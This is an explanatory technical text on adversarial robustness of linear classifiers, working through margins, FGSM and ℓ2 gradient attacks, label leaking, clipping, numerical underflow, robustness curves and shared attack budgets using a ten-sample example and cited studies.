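Fawzi and colleagues also ignore the true labels, so E adds 0.6 to the total although the classifier gets it wrong. They note that Szegedy and colleagues averaged the perturbations needed to misclassify each sample. E and J are already misclassified, so they count as zero under that definition and the average is 0.81. The average signed margin is 0.71. Because a classifier's score on the measure of Fawzi and colleagues rises when misclassified samples lie farther from the boundary, the measure makes sense only alongside the non-adversarial error.

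An average distance is also hard to interpret without another length to compare it with. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each sample's distance by the length (Euclidean norm) of its feature vector. Fawzi and colleagues scaled all their images to length 1 and trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 4s from 5s. It misclassified 7.0 per cent of the test images, and the average distance to its boundary was 0.08. The average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, nine times as far.

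Fawzi and colleagues also constructed a case in which a linear classifier makes no non-adversarial errors but has a tiny margin. Each image has 5 × 5 pixels and contains one line, vertical in the positive class and horizontal in the negative class. The positive images are also brighter by 0.02 in every pixel, and the negative images are darker by the same amount. The classifier adds up the pixels, divides by 5 and subtracts 1, so it sorts the images perfectly by brightness and ignores the direction of the line. Every image lies 0.1 from the boundary in the ℓ2 norm, so the smallest and the average margin are the same. In the ℓ∞ norm the margin is only 0.02. Darkening each pixel of a positive image by that amount puts it on the boundary, although its vertical line is still clearly visible.

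## How a gradient step moves a sample towards the boundary

An attacker who knows the weights of a linear classifier can calculate the smallest perturbation that changes a sample's predicted class. Attack programs usually instead compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and move the sample a fixed distance in a direction based on that gradient. This method also works on neural networks, which have no single list of weights that gives the direction. For a linear classifier with two classes, one such step increases the loss as much as any perturbation of the same size can.

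### The input gradient of the logistic loss

The logistic loss depends on the input only through y·f(x). If we call this quantity m, the loss is L = log(1 + exp(−m)), and as m increases it changes at the rate

dL/dm = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As feature i increases, m changes at the rate y·wi, so the gradient of m with respect to the input is y·w. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two:

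∇x L = −y·σ(−y·f(x))·w

This is the gradient −y·p·w from the first section, with p, the probability of the wrong label, written as σ(−y·f(x)). Because p is always positive, confidence can change the gradient's length but not its direction.

| Sample | Label y | y·f(x) | σ(−y·f(x)) | Input gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +1 | −3 | 0.953 | (−2.86, −3.81) | 4.76 |
| D | +1 | 1 | 0.269 | (−0.81, −1.08) | 1.34 |
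| H | −1 | 2 | 0.119 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.60 |
| C | +1 | 3 | 0.047 | (−0.14, −0.19) | 0.24 |
| A | +1 | 10 | 0.000045 | (−0.00014, −0.00018) | 0.00023 |

The gradient at E is about 21,000 times as long as the gradient at A, but they are exactly parallel. The gradient at A is short because the model is confident about A, but the direction to the boundary is the same. Goodfellow and colleagues give the sign of this gradient as −sign(w), which is correct only for the positive class. The sign for either class is −y·sign(w).

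### Two one-step attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues is for perturbations limited in the ℓ∞ norm. The corresponding attack for the ℓ2 norm, here called the ℓ2 step, appears in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, as the Fast Gradient L2 method. Both start from a sample x, its label y, the trained classifier and an attack strength ε, and both have three stages:

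1. Compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x.
2. Scale it. FGSM replaces each component of g with its sign (+1, −1 or 0) and multiplies by ε. The ℓ2 step divides g by its own length and multiplies by ε.
3. Add the result to x and return the perturbed input x′.

As formulas, the two attacks are

- FGSM: x′ = x + ε·sign(g)
- ℓ2 step: x′ = x + ε·g / ‖g‖2

For a linear classifier, the perturbations are −y·ε·sign(w) and −y·ε·w / ‖w‖2. The factor σ(−y·f(x)) drops out of both, so confidence does not affect how the sample moves.

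Without this scaling, the size of the gradient would have a large effect on how far a sample moves. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant, the Fast Gradient Value method, that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign. If we multiply the raw gradients in the table by 0.5, E moves 2.4 units and A about 0.0001, so we can no longer tell from the multiplier how far a sample has moved.

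The survey that lists the Fast Gradient L2 method also lists a version that divides the gradient by its largest component. This version stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but it moves the score less than FGSM does because it changes only one feature by the full ε. With weights of 3 and 4, it changes the features by 0.75ε and ε and moves the score by 6.25ε, while FGSM moves it by 7ε.

Neither attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. D lies only 0.14 from the line in the ℓ∞ norm, but FGSM with ε = 0.5 lowers both features by 0.5 and changes the score from 1 to −2.5. FGSM needs only one gradient, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes its main purpose as speed rather than finding the smallest perturbation.

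Since a linear classifier's weights are the same everywhere, each attack has only two possible perturbations for a given ε, one for each class. FGSM computes the same perturbation for C and D, and it flips both. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, for a linear classifier and data that satisfy a mild condition on how the samples spread out, a perturbation that flips one sample is very likely to flip others of the same class.

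### Sample C under both attacks

Both components of C's input gradient are negative, so FGSM with ε = 0.5 subtracts 0.5 from each feature. This is the ℓ∞ attack from the previous section. It moves C from (3, 1) to (2.5, 0.5) and lowers its score from 3 to −0.5, so the classifier misclassifies C.

The ℓ2 step divides the gradient by its length, 0.24, which gives (−0.6, −0.8), and halves the result. C moves by (−0.3, −0.4) to (2.7, 0.6), where the score is 8.1 + 2.4 − 10 = 0.5, and the classifier still classifies C correctly.

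FGSM succeeds here because its step is longer, not because its direction is better. Changing both features by 0.5 moves the sample a straight-line distance of 0.71, while the ℓ2 step moves it 0.5. If the ℓ2 step were also 0.71 long, it would lower the score to about −0.54, slightly lower than FGSM does. Per unit of distance, FGSM lowers the score by 4.95 and the ℓ2 step by 5. The two directions are nearly the same because the weights, 3 and 4, are nearly equal. The directions would differ much more if one weight were far larger.

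### Why one step is the worst case

The previous section showed that no perturbation of size at most ε can lower y·f(x) by more than ε‖w‖q, where q is 1 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2 for the ℓ2 norm. Both steps lower it by exactly this amount. The change that each causes, y·w·δ, is

- FGSM: y·w·δ = −ε·w·sign(w) = −ε‖w‖1
- ℓ2 step: y·w·δ = −ε·w·w / ‖w‖2 = −ε‖w‖2

The logistic loss always rises as y·f(x) falls, so no perturbation of the same size can raise the loss more than this step does. If the step doesn't flip a sample, no other perturbation of that size will. Goodfellow and colleagues call FGSM exact in this setting, whereas for a neural network it relies on a linear approximation of the loss.

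*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) derives the same result for logistic regression from the fact that the predicted probability either only rises or only falls as a feature increases. The loss is therefore highest at one end of the range the attacker can reach, and the sign of the gradient shows which end.

If the boundary is straight, a second step of size ε moves the sample no further. The gradient has the same direction at the new point, so the step would take the sample beyond the limit ε, and pulling it back within the limit would return it to where it was. Ten steps of size ε/10 end at the same point as one step of size ε. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so repeated steps usually cause more errors than a single step.

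With more than two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to several classes) combines several directions. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a sum over the rival classes, in which each rival's probability multiplies the gradient of its score minus the correct class's score. The gradient therefore points partly towards each rival's boundary, with weights that change with the model's confidence.

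The three-class example in the previous section shows how this can make a step fail. At (1.2, 2.725), class 1 leads class 2 by 4.5 and class 3 by 4, and the nearest boundary is with class 3, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.8. An attacker with ε = 0.82 can cross it by lowering x1 alone. But the gradient also points partly towards class 2, so the ℓ2 step also lowers x2 and leaves class 1 ahead of class 3 by 0.14. Many small steps within the same limit succeed because the gradient turns towards the class 3 boundary as the sample approaches it.

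### Samples that are already misclassified

Computing the loss requires a label, and an attack program can use either the true label or the one the classifier predicts. These are the same for a correctly classified sample, but they differ for the misclassified samples E and J, where the two labels give steps in opposite directions.

J has the true label −1, but the classifier predicts +1. With ε = 0.5, an ℓ2 step that uses the true label moves J to (2.3, 1.9) and raises its score from 2 to 4.5, further on the wrong side of the boundary. If the step uses the predicted label instead, J moves to (1.7, 1.1), where its score is −0.5 and it is classified correctly. This effect earlier raised the measured accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent. E also moves towards the boundary, but its score only rises from −3 to −0.5, so it stays misclassified.

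| Attack with ε = 0.5 | Errors using true labels | Errors using predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 step | D, E, H, J (4 of 10) | D, E, H (3 of 10) |
| FGSM | C, D, E, H, J (5 of 10) | C, D, H (3 of 10) |

FGSM with predicted labels corrects both E and J, so the measured error falls from 50 to 30 per cent. The two attacks then appear equally strong, although FGSM pushes one more correctly classified sample across the boundary than the ℓ2 step does.

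There is nevertheless a serious argument for using the predicted label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an image-recognition network on FGSM examples made with the true labels. The network then classified new images perturbed in the same way more accurately than the original images. They call this label leaking. They believe FGSM alters images so simply and predictably that the network learned to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. In the linear case, for example, every positive sample shifts by −ε·sign(w) and every negative sample by the opposite amount, so the direction of the shift depends on the true label.

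The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used attacks that did not depend on the true label. They recommend using the predicted label, and *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls this version FGSM-pred. How much the leak matters varies considerably. In an earlier digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, at most 79 of 10,000 test labels leaked, far too few to hide the damage the attack did.

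Both problems come from attacking samples that the classifier already gets wrong, since for all others the two labels lead to the same step. The simplest remedy is to skip those samples and count them as errors. *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), the FGSM tutorial for the PyTorch library, does this by attacking only the images that the network classifies correctly, then dividing the number still correct after the attack by the size of the whole test set. For the ten samples and the ℓ2 step, this gives the correct figure of 6 out of 10. Accuracy under attack can then never exceed ordinary accuracy, whatever the network has learned about the attack.

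### Clipping to the valid range

Features often have a limited range of valid values. A pixel can't be darker than black, for example, so attack programs usually clip the perturbed image, replacing any value outside the valid range with the nearest valid one. In Inkawhich's code, the range is 0 to 1.

For example, if the first feature in the ten-point example is limited to values from 0 to 4 and the second to values from 0 to 2, all ten samples are within the limits. H lies at (0, 2) with the label −1 and a score of −2. Without clipping, the ℓ2 step with ε = 0.5 moves it to (0.3, 2.4), where the score is 0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong. Clipping returns the second feature to 2, which lowers the score to −1.1, and H is still classified correctly. The second feature has the larger weight but is already at its maximum, so an attacker can raise the score only by increasing the first feature,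 which takes a change of 0.67 to bring the score to zero. The distance formula gives H an ℓ2 margin of only 0.4 because it ignores the limits.

Clipping makes FGSM weaker, but for a linear classifier it is still the most damaging attack that keeps each feature within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. Each feature contributes to the score separately, so the most damaging perturbation moves each one as far as both limits allow, which is where clipped FGSM leaves it.

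Clipping can leave an ℓ2 step shorter than ε allows, so the attack can miss a flip that was possible. With ε = 0.7, the step moves H by (0.42, 0.56), and clipping reduces this to (0.42, 0). The score is then −0.74, which doesn't flip H. Moving the first feature by the full 0.7 instead gives a score of 0.1 and flips H.

*Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (2020) gives an exact method for calculating how much to enlarge a perturbation so that it has the desired size after clipping, without repeated trial and error. The paper uses random noise as its example, but the method applies to any perturbation. Applying it to the ℓ2 step for H gives (0.7, 0). For a linear classifier, the rescaled step is again the worst possible, because the features that can still move share the remaining length in proportion to their weights.

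Clipping can affect a large share of the features. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, with nearly every pixel at one end of the range or the other. Such a pixel can change in only one direction, and clipping cancels any change in the other.

### Gradients that round to zero

In exact arithmetic, σ(−y·f(x)) is never zero. But standard 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999999998, the computer stores 1. A program that subtracts this from 1 to get the probability of the wrong label then gets exactly zero, which makes every component of the gradient zero.

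With the logistic loss, this happens once y·f(x) exceeds about 17. The example rule stays below this limit, since its highest score is 10. But if we multiply the weights and b by 20, D's score becomes 20 and the other correct samples' scores are even further from zero. The boundary doesn't move, and D is still 0.2 from it. FGSM now computes a gradient of (0, 0) for all eight correct samples. The sign of that gradient is also (0, 0), so the samples don't move. The measured adversarial error is zero at every attack strength, and the measured robust error stays at 20 per cent, from E and J, which the rule misclassifies without any attack. The ℓ2 step also fails, because it divides zero by zero. In 64-bit arithmetic the limit is about 37, so the attack would flip D but not H, whose score is −40.

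Both attacks rescale the gradient, so a very small gradient is harmless as long as it isn't zero. Computing σ(−y·f(x)) directly instead of by subtraction therefore postpones the failure, but 32-bit numbers lose accuracy below about 10⁻³⁸ and eventually become zero as well.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in networks that detect whether a voter has filled in an oval on a ballot paper. One test image was an artificial mark of a kind designed to lie close to the border between marked and not marked. ResNet-20 gave it scores of 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "not marked". The probability of the wrong answer was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computation turned into zero. In one test, all 500 filled ovals produced a zero gradient at the first step in two of the networks, while none did in a linear classifier.

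The networks had no defence against attacks, but they were so confident that they looked robust to repeated-step attacks with the cross-entropy loss. Mahmood and colleagues then ran the same attack with the difference between the two scores as the loss. They tested two versions of ResNet-20, one trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled ovals and one trained on ambiguous marks as well. The figures are the percentages of test images each version still classified correctly, with ε given in the ℓ∞ norm as a share of the brightness range.

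| Training images | Loss used by the attack | ε = 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ovals only | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Clear ovals only | Score difference | 100 | 99.5 | 50 | 0 |
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
| With ambiguous marks | Score difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the network trained on clear ovals, the faulty attack gives nearly the right accuracy up to 16/255, though only by luck. For the other network, it is badly wrong at every ε. Two signs of the fault are visible even without a better attack for comparison. First, accuracy rises from 16.8 to 64.7 per cent as ε grows. Under the worst perturbation it cannot rise, because a larger ε only gives the attacker more options. Second, at 255/255 the attacker can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should be zero for any network that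 can tell blank ovals from filled ones at all.

The most direct remedy is to use the score instead of the loss. For a linear classifier, the gradient of y·f(x) is y·w, which has the same length for every sample, however confident the classifier is. Using the score can't change the direction of the step in this case, and the linear classifier in the ballot experiment had the same accuracy under both losses at every strength tested. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) also recommends computing the gradient from the scores when the predicted probability is 1. In its tests on two networks whose outputs vary randomly from run to run, this strengthened the attack on only one, so rounding is not the only reason a gradient attack can underperform.

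With two classes, an attacker can also move the sample in the same direction by lowering the loss for the wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one. The factor in front of w is then the probability of the correct label, which is close to 1 when the usual factor is close to 0.

Yu and colleagues keep the loss and the label but rescale the scores before computing the loss. An earlier method divided all scores by the gap between the highest two, treating the gap as a fixed number, so that the leading class always led by 1. In a two-class problem, the wrong label then always has a probability of 0.27, as it did for D under the original rule. Yu and colleagues instead choose the lead that minimises the largest relative error from rounding. For two classes, their formula gives a lead of about 1.28, which makes the gradient only 3.5 per cent larger than a lead of 1 does, so nearly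 all of the benefit in that case comes from rescaling at all rather than from the exact choice of lead.

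## How many samples an attack of a given strength flips

The robust error of a linear classifier at attack strength ε is the share of samples whose signed margin is at most ε:

R_rob(ε) = share of samples with y·f(x) / ‖w‖q ≤ ε

This follows from the rule for flipping a sample. Misclassified samples have margins of zero or less, so they count as errors at every strength. We can therefore calculate the robust error at all strengths from one list of margins, without running an attack.

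### The error curve

For ε ≥ 0, the robust error is the cumulative distribution function of the signed margins, meaning the share of samples whose signed margin is at most ε. At ε = 0 it equals the non-adversarial error, and it rises each time ε reaches the margin of another sample. For the ten samples and the rule 3x1 + 4x2 − 10, it starts at 20 per cent because E and J are misclassified without an attack.

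| ε | Flipped in the ℓ2 norm | Robust error (%) | Flipped in the ℓ∞ norm | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | none | 20 |
| 0.25 | D | 30 | D | 30 |
| 0.5 | D, H | 40 | C, D, H | 50 |
| 0.75 | C, D, H | 50 | B, C, D, H, I | 70 |
| 1 | B, C, D, H, I | 70 | B, C, D, G, H, I | 80 |
| 1.5 | B, C, D, G, H, I | 80 | all eight | 100 |
| 2 | all eight | 100 | all eight | 100 |

Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 flips three more samples in each norm, but increasing it from 1 to 1.25 in the ℓ2 norm flips no more, because no sample has a margin between 0.8 and 1.3. With a large dataset, the number of flipped samples rises smoothly with strength, and it rises fastest where the most samples have similar margins.

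Below zero, the distribution function gives the error that would remain if someone moved every sample that far in the direction that helps the classifier. At −0.5 it is 10 per cent, because the move would correct J but not E.

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) calls the graph of the robust error against ε a robustness curve. It also defines a margin curve, which uses the prediction-change definition and so always starts at zero. For the ten samples in the ℓ2 norm, the two curves coincide when ε is above 0.6, because the attacker can then change the predictions for both misclassified samples.

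For a linear classifier, Göpfert and colleagues prove that the curves of robust error against attack strength for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are stretched copies of one another. With weights of 3 and 4, an ℓ∞ attack of strength ε flips the same samples as an ℓ2 attack of strength 1.4ε, so an ℓ∞ attack of strength 0.5 matches an ℓ2 attack of strength 0.7. This does not hold for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic decision boundary. The robust error jumps from 0 to 1 at a single strength in the ℓ2 norm, but climbs in several steps in the other two norms because the points' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the boundary vary.

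### Equal errors without an attack, different errors under one

The non-adversarial error sets the error curve's height at zero attack strength. The rest of the curve depends on how far the correctly classified samples lie from the decision boundary, and these distances can differ greatly between two classifiers that agree on every prediction.

The rule x1 + x2 − 2.5 makes the same ten predictions as the example rule, including the two mistakes, but its boundary has a different slope, so the margins change. D, H and I now each have an ℓ2 margin of 0.35, and B, C and G each have a margin of 1.06.

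| ε in the ℓ2 norm | Robust error of 3x1 + 4x2 − 10 (%) | Robust error of x1 + x2 − 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 70 | 80 |

Which rule is better changes three times as the attack strength rises from 0.3 to 1.2. At 0.3, the new rule is better because D is farther from its boundary. At 0.5, it is worse because I is much closer to its boundary, at a distance of 0.35 instead of 0.8.

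The average margin isn't enough to choose between the two rules either, because it doesn't show where their robustness curves cross. If misclassified samples count as zero, the average equals the area between the robustness curve and the 100 per cent line, which is 0.81 for the old rule and 0.85 for the new one.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, give an example of two classifiers that make no errors on unperturbed data, one with a smooth decision boundary and the other with a wavy one. At some attack strength ε, the smooth classifier has a robust error of 50 per cent and the wavy one has none. At 2ε, the smooth classifier's error is still 50 per cent, but the wavy one's has risen to 100 per cent. They also prove that, for any two non-overlapping sets of attack strengths, one can construct data and two classifiers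 so that one classifier has the lower robust error at every strength in the first set and the other does at every strength in the second.

Such reversals also occur with trained networks. Risse and colleagues attacked published CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ norm and found these robust errors, in per cent:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 99 | 100 |
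| Adversarial training | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| A loss designed for robustness | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Adversarial training with a penalty on small margins | 42 | 63 | 84 |

Adversarial training, which fits the network to perturbed samples, ranks first at 1/255 and last among these three defences at 8/255. The figures are lower bounds because the attacks may have missed some errors, but missed errors alone are unlikely to explain its change from 5 points ahead of the robust loss to 19 points behind it.

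A researcher who tests at one strength can therefore make either of two methods look better, even unintentionally. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at a single strength. Training methods can also be tuned to a single test strength. If a method moves samples only just out of reach of an attack at that strength, its reported error is low, but a slightly stronger attack still flips them. On MNIST, one network's curve changed slope at about 0.1, the strength it had trained against, which Risse and colleagues read as a possible sign of this.

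Changing the norm can also change how two linear classifiers compare. Each classifier's curve stretches by its own factor, so two curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another.

### The curve for two normally distributed classes

If the data distribution is known, one can calculate the whole curve without samples. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, do this for two equally common classes that differ only in their means. The features are independent and normally distributed, and every feature has the same standard deviation σ in both classes.

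Let μ be the vector from the midpoint between the two means to the mean of the positive class, and let b′ be the classifier's score at the midpoint. The mean of the positive class then has a score of w·μ + b′, and the mean of the negative class has −w·μ + b′. Dividing by the length of the weights and adjusting for the label gives the signed margins of the two means:

- m_pos = (w·μ + b′) / ‖w‖2
- m_neg = (w·μ − b′) / ‖w‖2

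A sample differs from its class mean by independent normal noise in each feature, with standard deviation σ. The score adds up these noise terms, each multiplied by its weight, so the noise in the score is also normal, with standard deviation σ‖w‖2. Dividing the score by ‖w‖2 gives the signed margin, which is therefore normally distributed with standard deviation σ and mean m_pos for the positive class or m_neg for the negative class.

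The share of margins up to ε then comes from Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since half of the samples belong to each class,

R_rob(ε) = ½·Φ((ε − m_pos)/σ) + ½·Φ((ε − m_neg)/σ)

R_rob(0) is the non-adversarial error, and R_rob(ε) − R_rob(0) is the adversarial error. Shi and Ding derive the same formula by calculating the adversarial error first, as the probability that a sample is classified correctly but has a score within ε‖w‖2 of zero, and then adding the non-adversarial error.

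The Bayes classifier for these data has weights parallel to μ and a boundary halfway between the means. Each mean is therefore ‖μ‖ from the boundary, and the formula simplifies to Φ((ε − ‖μ‖)/σ). When ‖μ‖ = 2σ, the errors are as follows.

| ε | Non-adversarial error (%) | Adversarial error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 0.5σ | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| σ | 2.3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
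| 1.5σ | 2.3 | 28.6 | 30.9 |
| 2σ | 2.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
| 3σ | 2.3 | 81.9 | 84.1 |

An attack half as strong as the distance from the class mean to the boundary multiplies the error by seven. The error rises slowly at first because few samples lie near the boundary. It rises fastest at a strength of 2σ, where the attack reaches the dense middle of each class. Beyond that strength, a constant classifier has a lower error, as in Dohmatob's example.

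By the same formula, a distance of 3σ between each mean and the boundary gives a non-adversarial error of about 0.1 per cent. The distance must increase to 3σ + ε for the robust error at strength ε to be that low.

These numbers depend heavily on there being few samples between the classes. Vilucchio and colleagues study linear classifiers on data without such a gap. All their features come from one normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a linear rule, with or without random noise, assigns the labels. They calculate the adversarial error by integrating over distances from the boundary, from zero up to the attack strength ε, to count the correctly classified samples in that range. These are again the samples with positive margins up to ε. If the labels have no noise and the classifier matches the labelling rule exactly, this error is 2Φ(ε) − 1 in the ℓ2 norm. That classifier has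 a non-adversarial error of zero, yet its robust error is 38 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 68 per cent at ε = 1. In the two-class example, the Bayes classifier makes some mistakes on unperturbed data, but its robust error is only 6.7 and 15.9 per cent at the same strengths. The perfect classifier's robust error is higher because its boundary runs through the densest part of the data.

For other norms, Shi and Ding multiply ε in the formula by ‖w‖q / ‖w‖2. With weights of 3 and 4 and an ℓ∞ attack, this factor is 7/5, as in the ten-point example.

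### A slip in the formula for tilted boundaries

A trained classifier seldom has weights exactly parallel to μ. If θ is the angle between them and the boundary still passes through the midpoint, the distance from each mean to the boundary shrinks to ‖μ‖·cos θ. The attacker, however, moves samples at right angles to the actual boundary, so the full ε still counts. The general formula then becomes

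R_rob(ε) = Φ((ε − ‖μ‖·cos θ)/σ)

The 2019 preprint of Shi and Ding contains a simplified formula for this case that multiplies ε by cos θ as well. This doesn't follow from their general formula, and their appendix leaves ε unmultiplied when it treats other norms. The mistake makes a tilted classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose ‖μ‖ = 2σ, ε = σ and cos θ = 0.8, the cosine of the angle between the weights (3, 4) and the second feature's axis. The general formula gives a robust error of 27.4 per cent, and the simplified one gives 21.2 per cent. The two formulas agree when θ is zero, so the mistake doesn't affect the figures for the Bayes classifier.

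In the published version, Shi and Ding keep the general formula but leave out the simplified one. They also leave out the experiment that tested the formula, so only the preprint describes that experiment.

For that experiment, Shi and Ding generated 5,000 samples with 361 features and σ = 1, and placed the class means on either side of zero along the first feature. They trained a linear support vector machine on 4,000 samples, using the default settings of the scikit-learn library. For each of the other 1,000 samples, they checked whether a perturbation within the limit could flip its predicted class. They tried several distances between the means and three attack strengths (0.95, 1.9 and 5.7 in the ℓ2 norm), and repeated each combination 1,000 times.

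The strengths are 5, 10 and 30 per cent of 19, which is roughly the length of the random noise in a sample with 361 features. They are much larger relative to the distance between the classes. If each class mean lies a distance of 2 from the boundary, the formula gives robust errors of 14.7, 46.0 and 99.99 per cent even for the Bayes classifier.

Shi and Ding plot the average error rates against the formula's predictions and describe the agreement as very good. Each average rests on a million test classifications, so chance is very unlikely to explain the match. But the test samples came from exactly the distribution that the formula assumes, and for such samples the formula follows mathematically from the classifier's weights and constant. The experiment is therefore a good check on the algebra and the code, but it provides no evidence that margins in real datasets are normally distributed.

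The support vector machine classified unperturbed samples fairly well once each class mean was more than 2 from the midpoint, but it became robust only when the classes were much farther apart. When they were closer together, the constant b varied a lot between repetitions, and the measured curves became somewhat irregular.

### A budget shared between samples

So far, each sample has had its own limit on how far it can move. An attacker who can move each sample by up to 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm can't flip any of the ten, because the smallest positive margin is D's, at 0.2. The attacker can't move D further by using the allowance for another sample, such as A.

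*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) studies an attacker who can divide a limited amount of movement among the samples. The limit applies to the Wasserstein distance between the original and perturbed data, which is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. Labels stay fixed. With ten equally weighted samples and an average movement of 0.1, the attacker can move the samples by a total distance of 1.

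The best way to spend it is to start with the smallest margin and work upwards:

1. E and J are already wrong and cost nothing.
2. D costs 0.2, which leaves 0.8.
3. H costs 0.4, which leaves 0.4.
4. C costs 0.6, which is more than the attacker has left.

With the shared budget, the attacker can therefore flip D and H, which raises the robust error from 20 to 40 per cent. Ho-Nguyen and Wright also let the attacker move part of a sample's weight. This makes sense if each sample stands for many similar inputs, only some of which the attacker alters. The attacker can then use the remaining 0.4 of the budget to flip two thirds of C, which brings the worst-case error to 46.7 per cent.

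The paper identifies this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which the goal is to fit the most value into a bag of limited capacity and items can be divided. Every flipped sample counts equally here, so the attack first flips the samples that need the least movement. If the budget is too small to flip one whole sample, the worst-case error is the non-adversarial error plus the budget divided by the smallest positive margin. With a non-adversarial error of 20 per cent, an average movement of 0.01 and a smallest positive margin of 0.2, the worst-case error is 25 per cent.

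A shared budget is always at least as damaging as a per-sample limit of the same size, because moving every sample by at most ε also keeps the average movement at or below ε. A per-sample attack needs a limit of 2, the margin of A and F, to flip all eight correct samples. An attack with a shared budget can flip them with an average movement of 0.81, which is the average margin when misclassified samples count as zero. The average margin is therefore the shared budget at which the error reaches 100 per cent, although it was a poor guide to what a per-sample attack can do.

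With a smaller budget, the error an attacker can cause depends only on the smallest margins. To raise the worst-case error to 50 per cent, the attacker must move the five samples with the smallest margins, E, J, D, H and C, across the boundary. This takes a total movement of 1.2, or an average of 0.12 over all ten samples. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the classifier with the lowest worst-case error under a given budget is the one with the highest average over some fraction of the smallest margins. That fraction equals the lowest worst-case error, so a larger budget includes more samples in the average.

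*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of limit on the same networks. It also includes an intermediate limit on the root mean square of the movements, which counts a few large movements more heavily than many small ones. The table gives the paper's results for one CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, next to those for the ten samples, with ε = 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. Under the shared budgets, the attacker may move part of a sample's weight.

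| What ε limits | Robust error, ten samples (%) | Robust error, CIFAR-10 network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20 | 15.4 |
| Movement of each sample | 20 | 44.5 |
| Root mean square of the movements | 33.8 | 74.8 |
| Average movement | 46.7 | 87.1 |

The network's figures are the highest errors that any of the tested attacks achieved, so the worst-case errors may be higher. At the same nominal strength, the network misclassifies fewer than half or nearly nine tenths of the images, depending on whether ε applies to each sample or to the whole set. A reported strength therefore means little unless one knows which of the two it refers to.

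A shared budget produces larger errors, but it lets individual samples move much farther than ε. Under the shared budget of 0.1, H moves 0.4, four times the average. For the two shared budgets, Le and colleagues used a search that could change a single image by up to 32/255 per pixel, about an eighth of the brightness range. If the purpose of ε is to keep every altered image looking like the original, the per-sample limit is the right one, because a shared budget doesn't ensure that. A shared budget suits an attacker with a fixed total amount of effort, or a gradual change in the data that affects some inputs more than others.

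## Why small changes to many features suffice and random noise seldom does

An attacker can shift the score a lot by changing many features slightly, because the effects add up. They add up to little in the ten-point example, which has only two features, but a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 features.

### The experiment with 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of the unperturbed images. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error to 99 per cent.

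When the attack uses true labels, the 1.6 per cent of samples that were already misclassified stay misclassified. The non-adversarial error is therefore 1.6 per cent, the adversarial error about 97.4 per cent, and the robust error, their sum, 99 per cent. These figures are exact apart from rounding, since FGSM is the worst-case attack here. The robust error is higher than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing because the attack moves nearly every 3 to the 7s' side of the boundary and nearly every 7 to the 3s' side.

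A change of 0.25 per pixel is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it because the images are nearly binary, so a classifier should cope with values that vary over a range of 0.5, and people read the altered digits easily. The perturbation has a straight-line (ℓ2) length of 0.25 × 28 = 7. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisited this experiment and got nearly the same error with less distortion by using the ℓ2 step.

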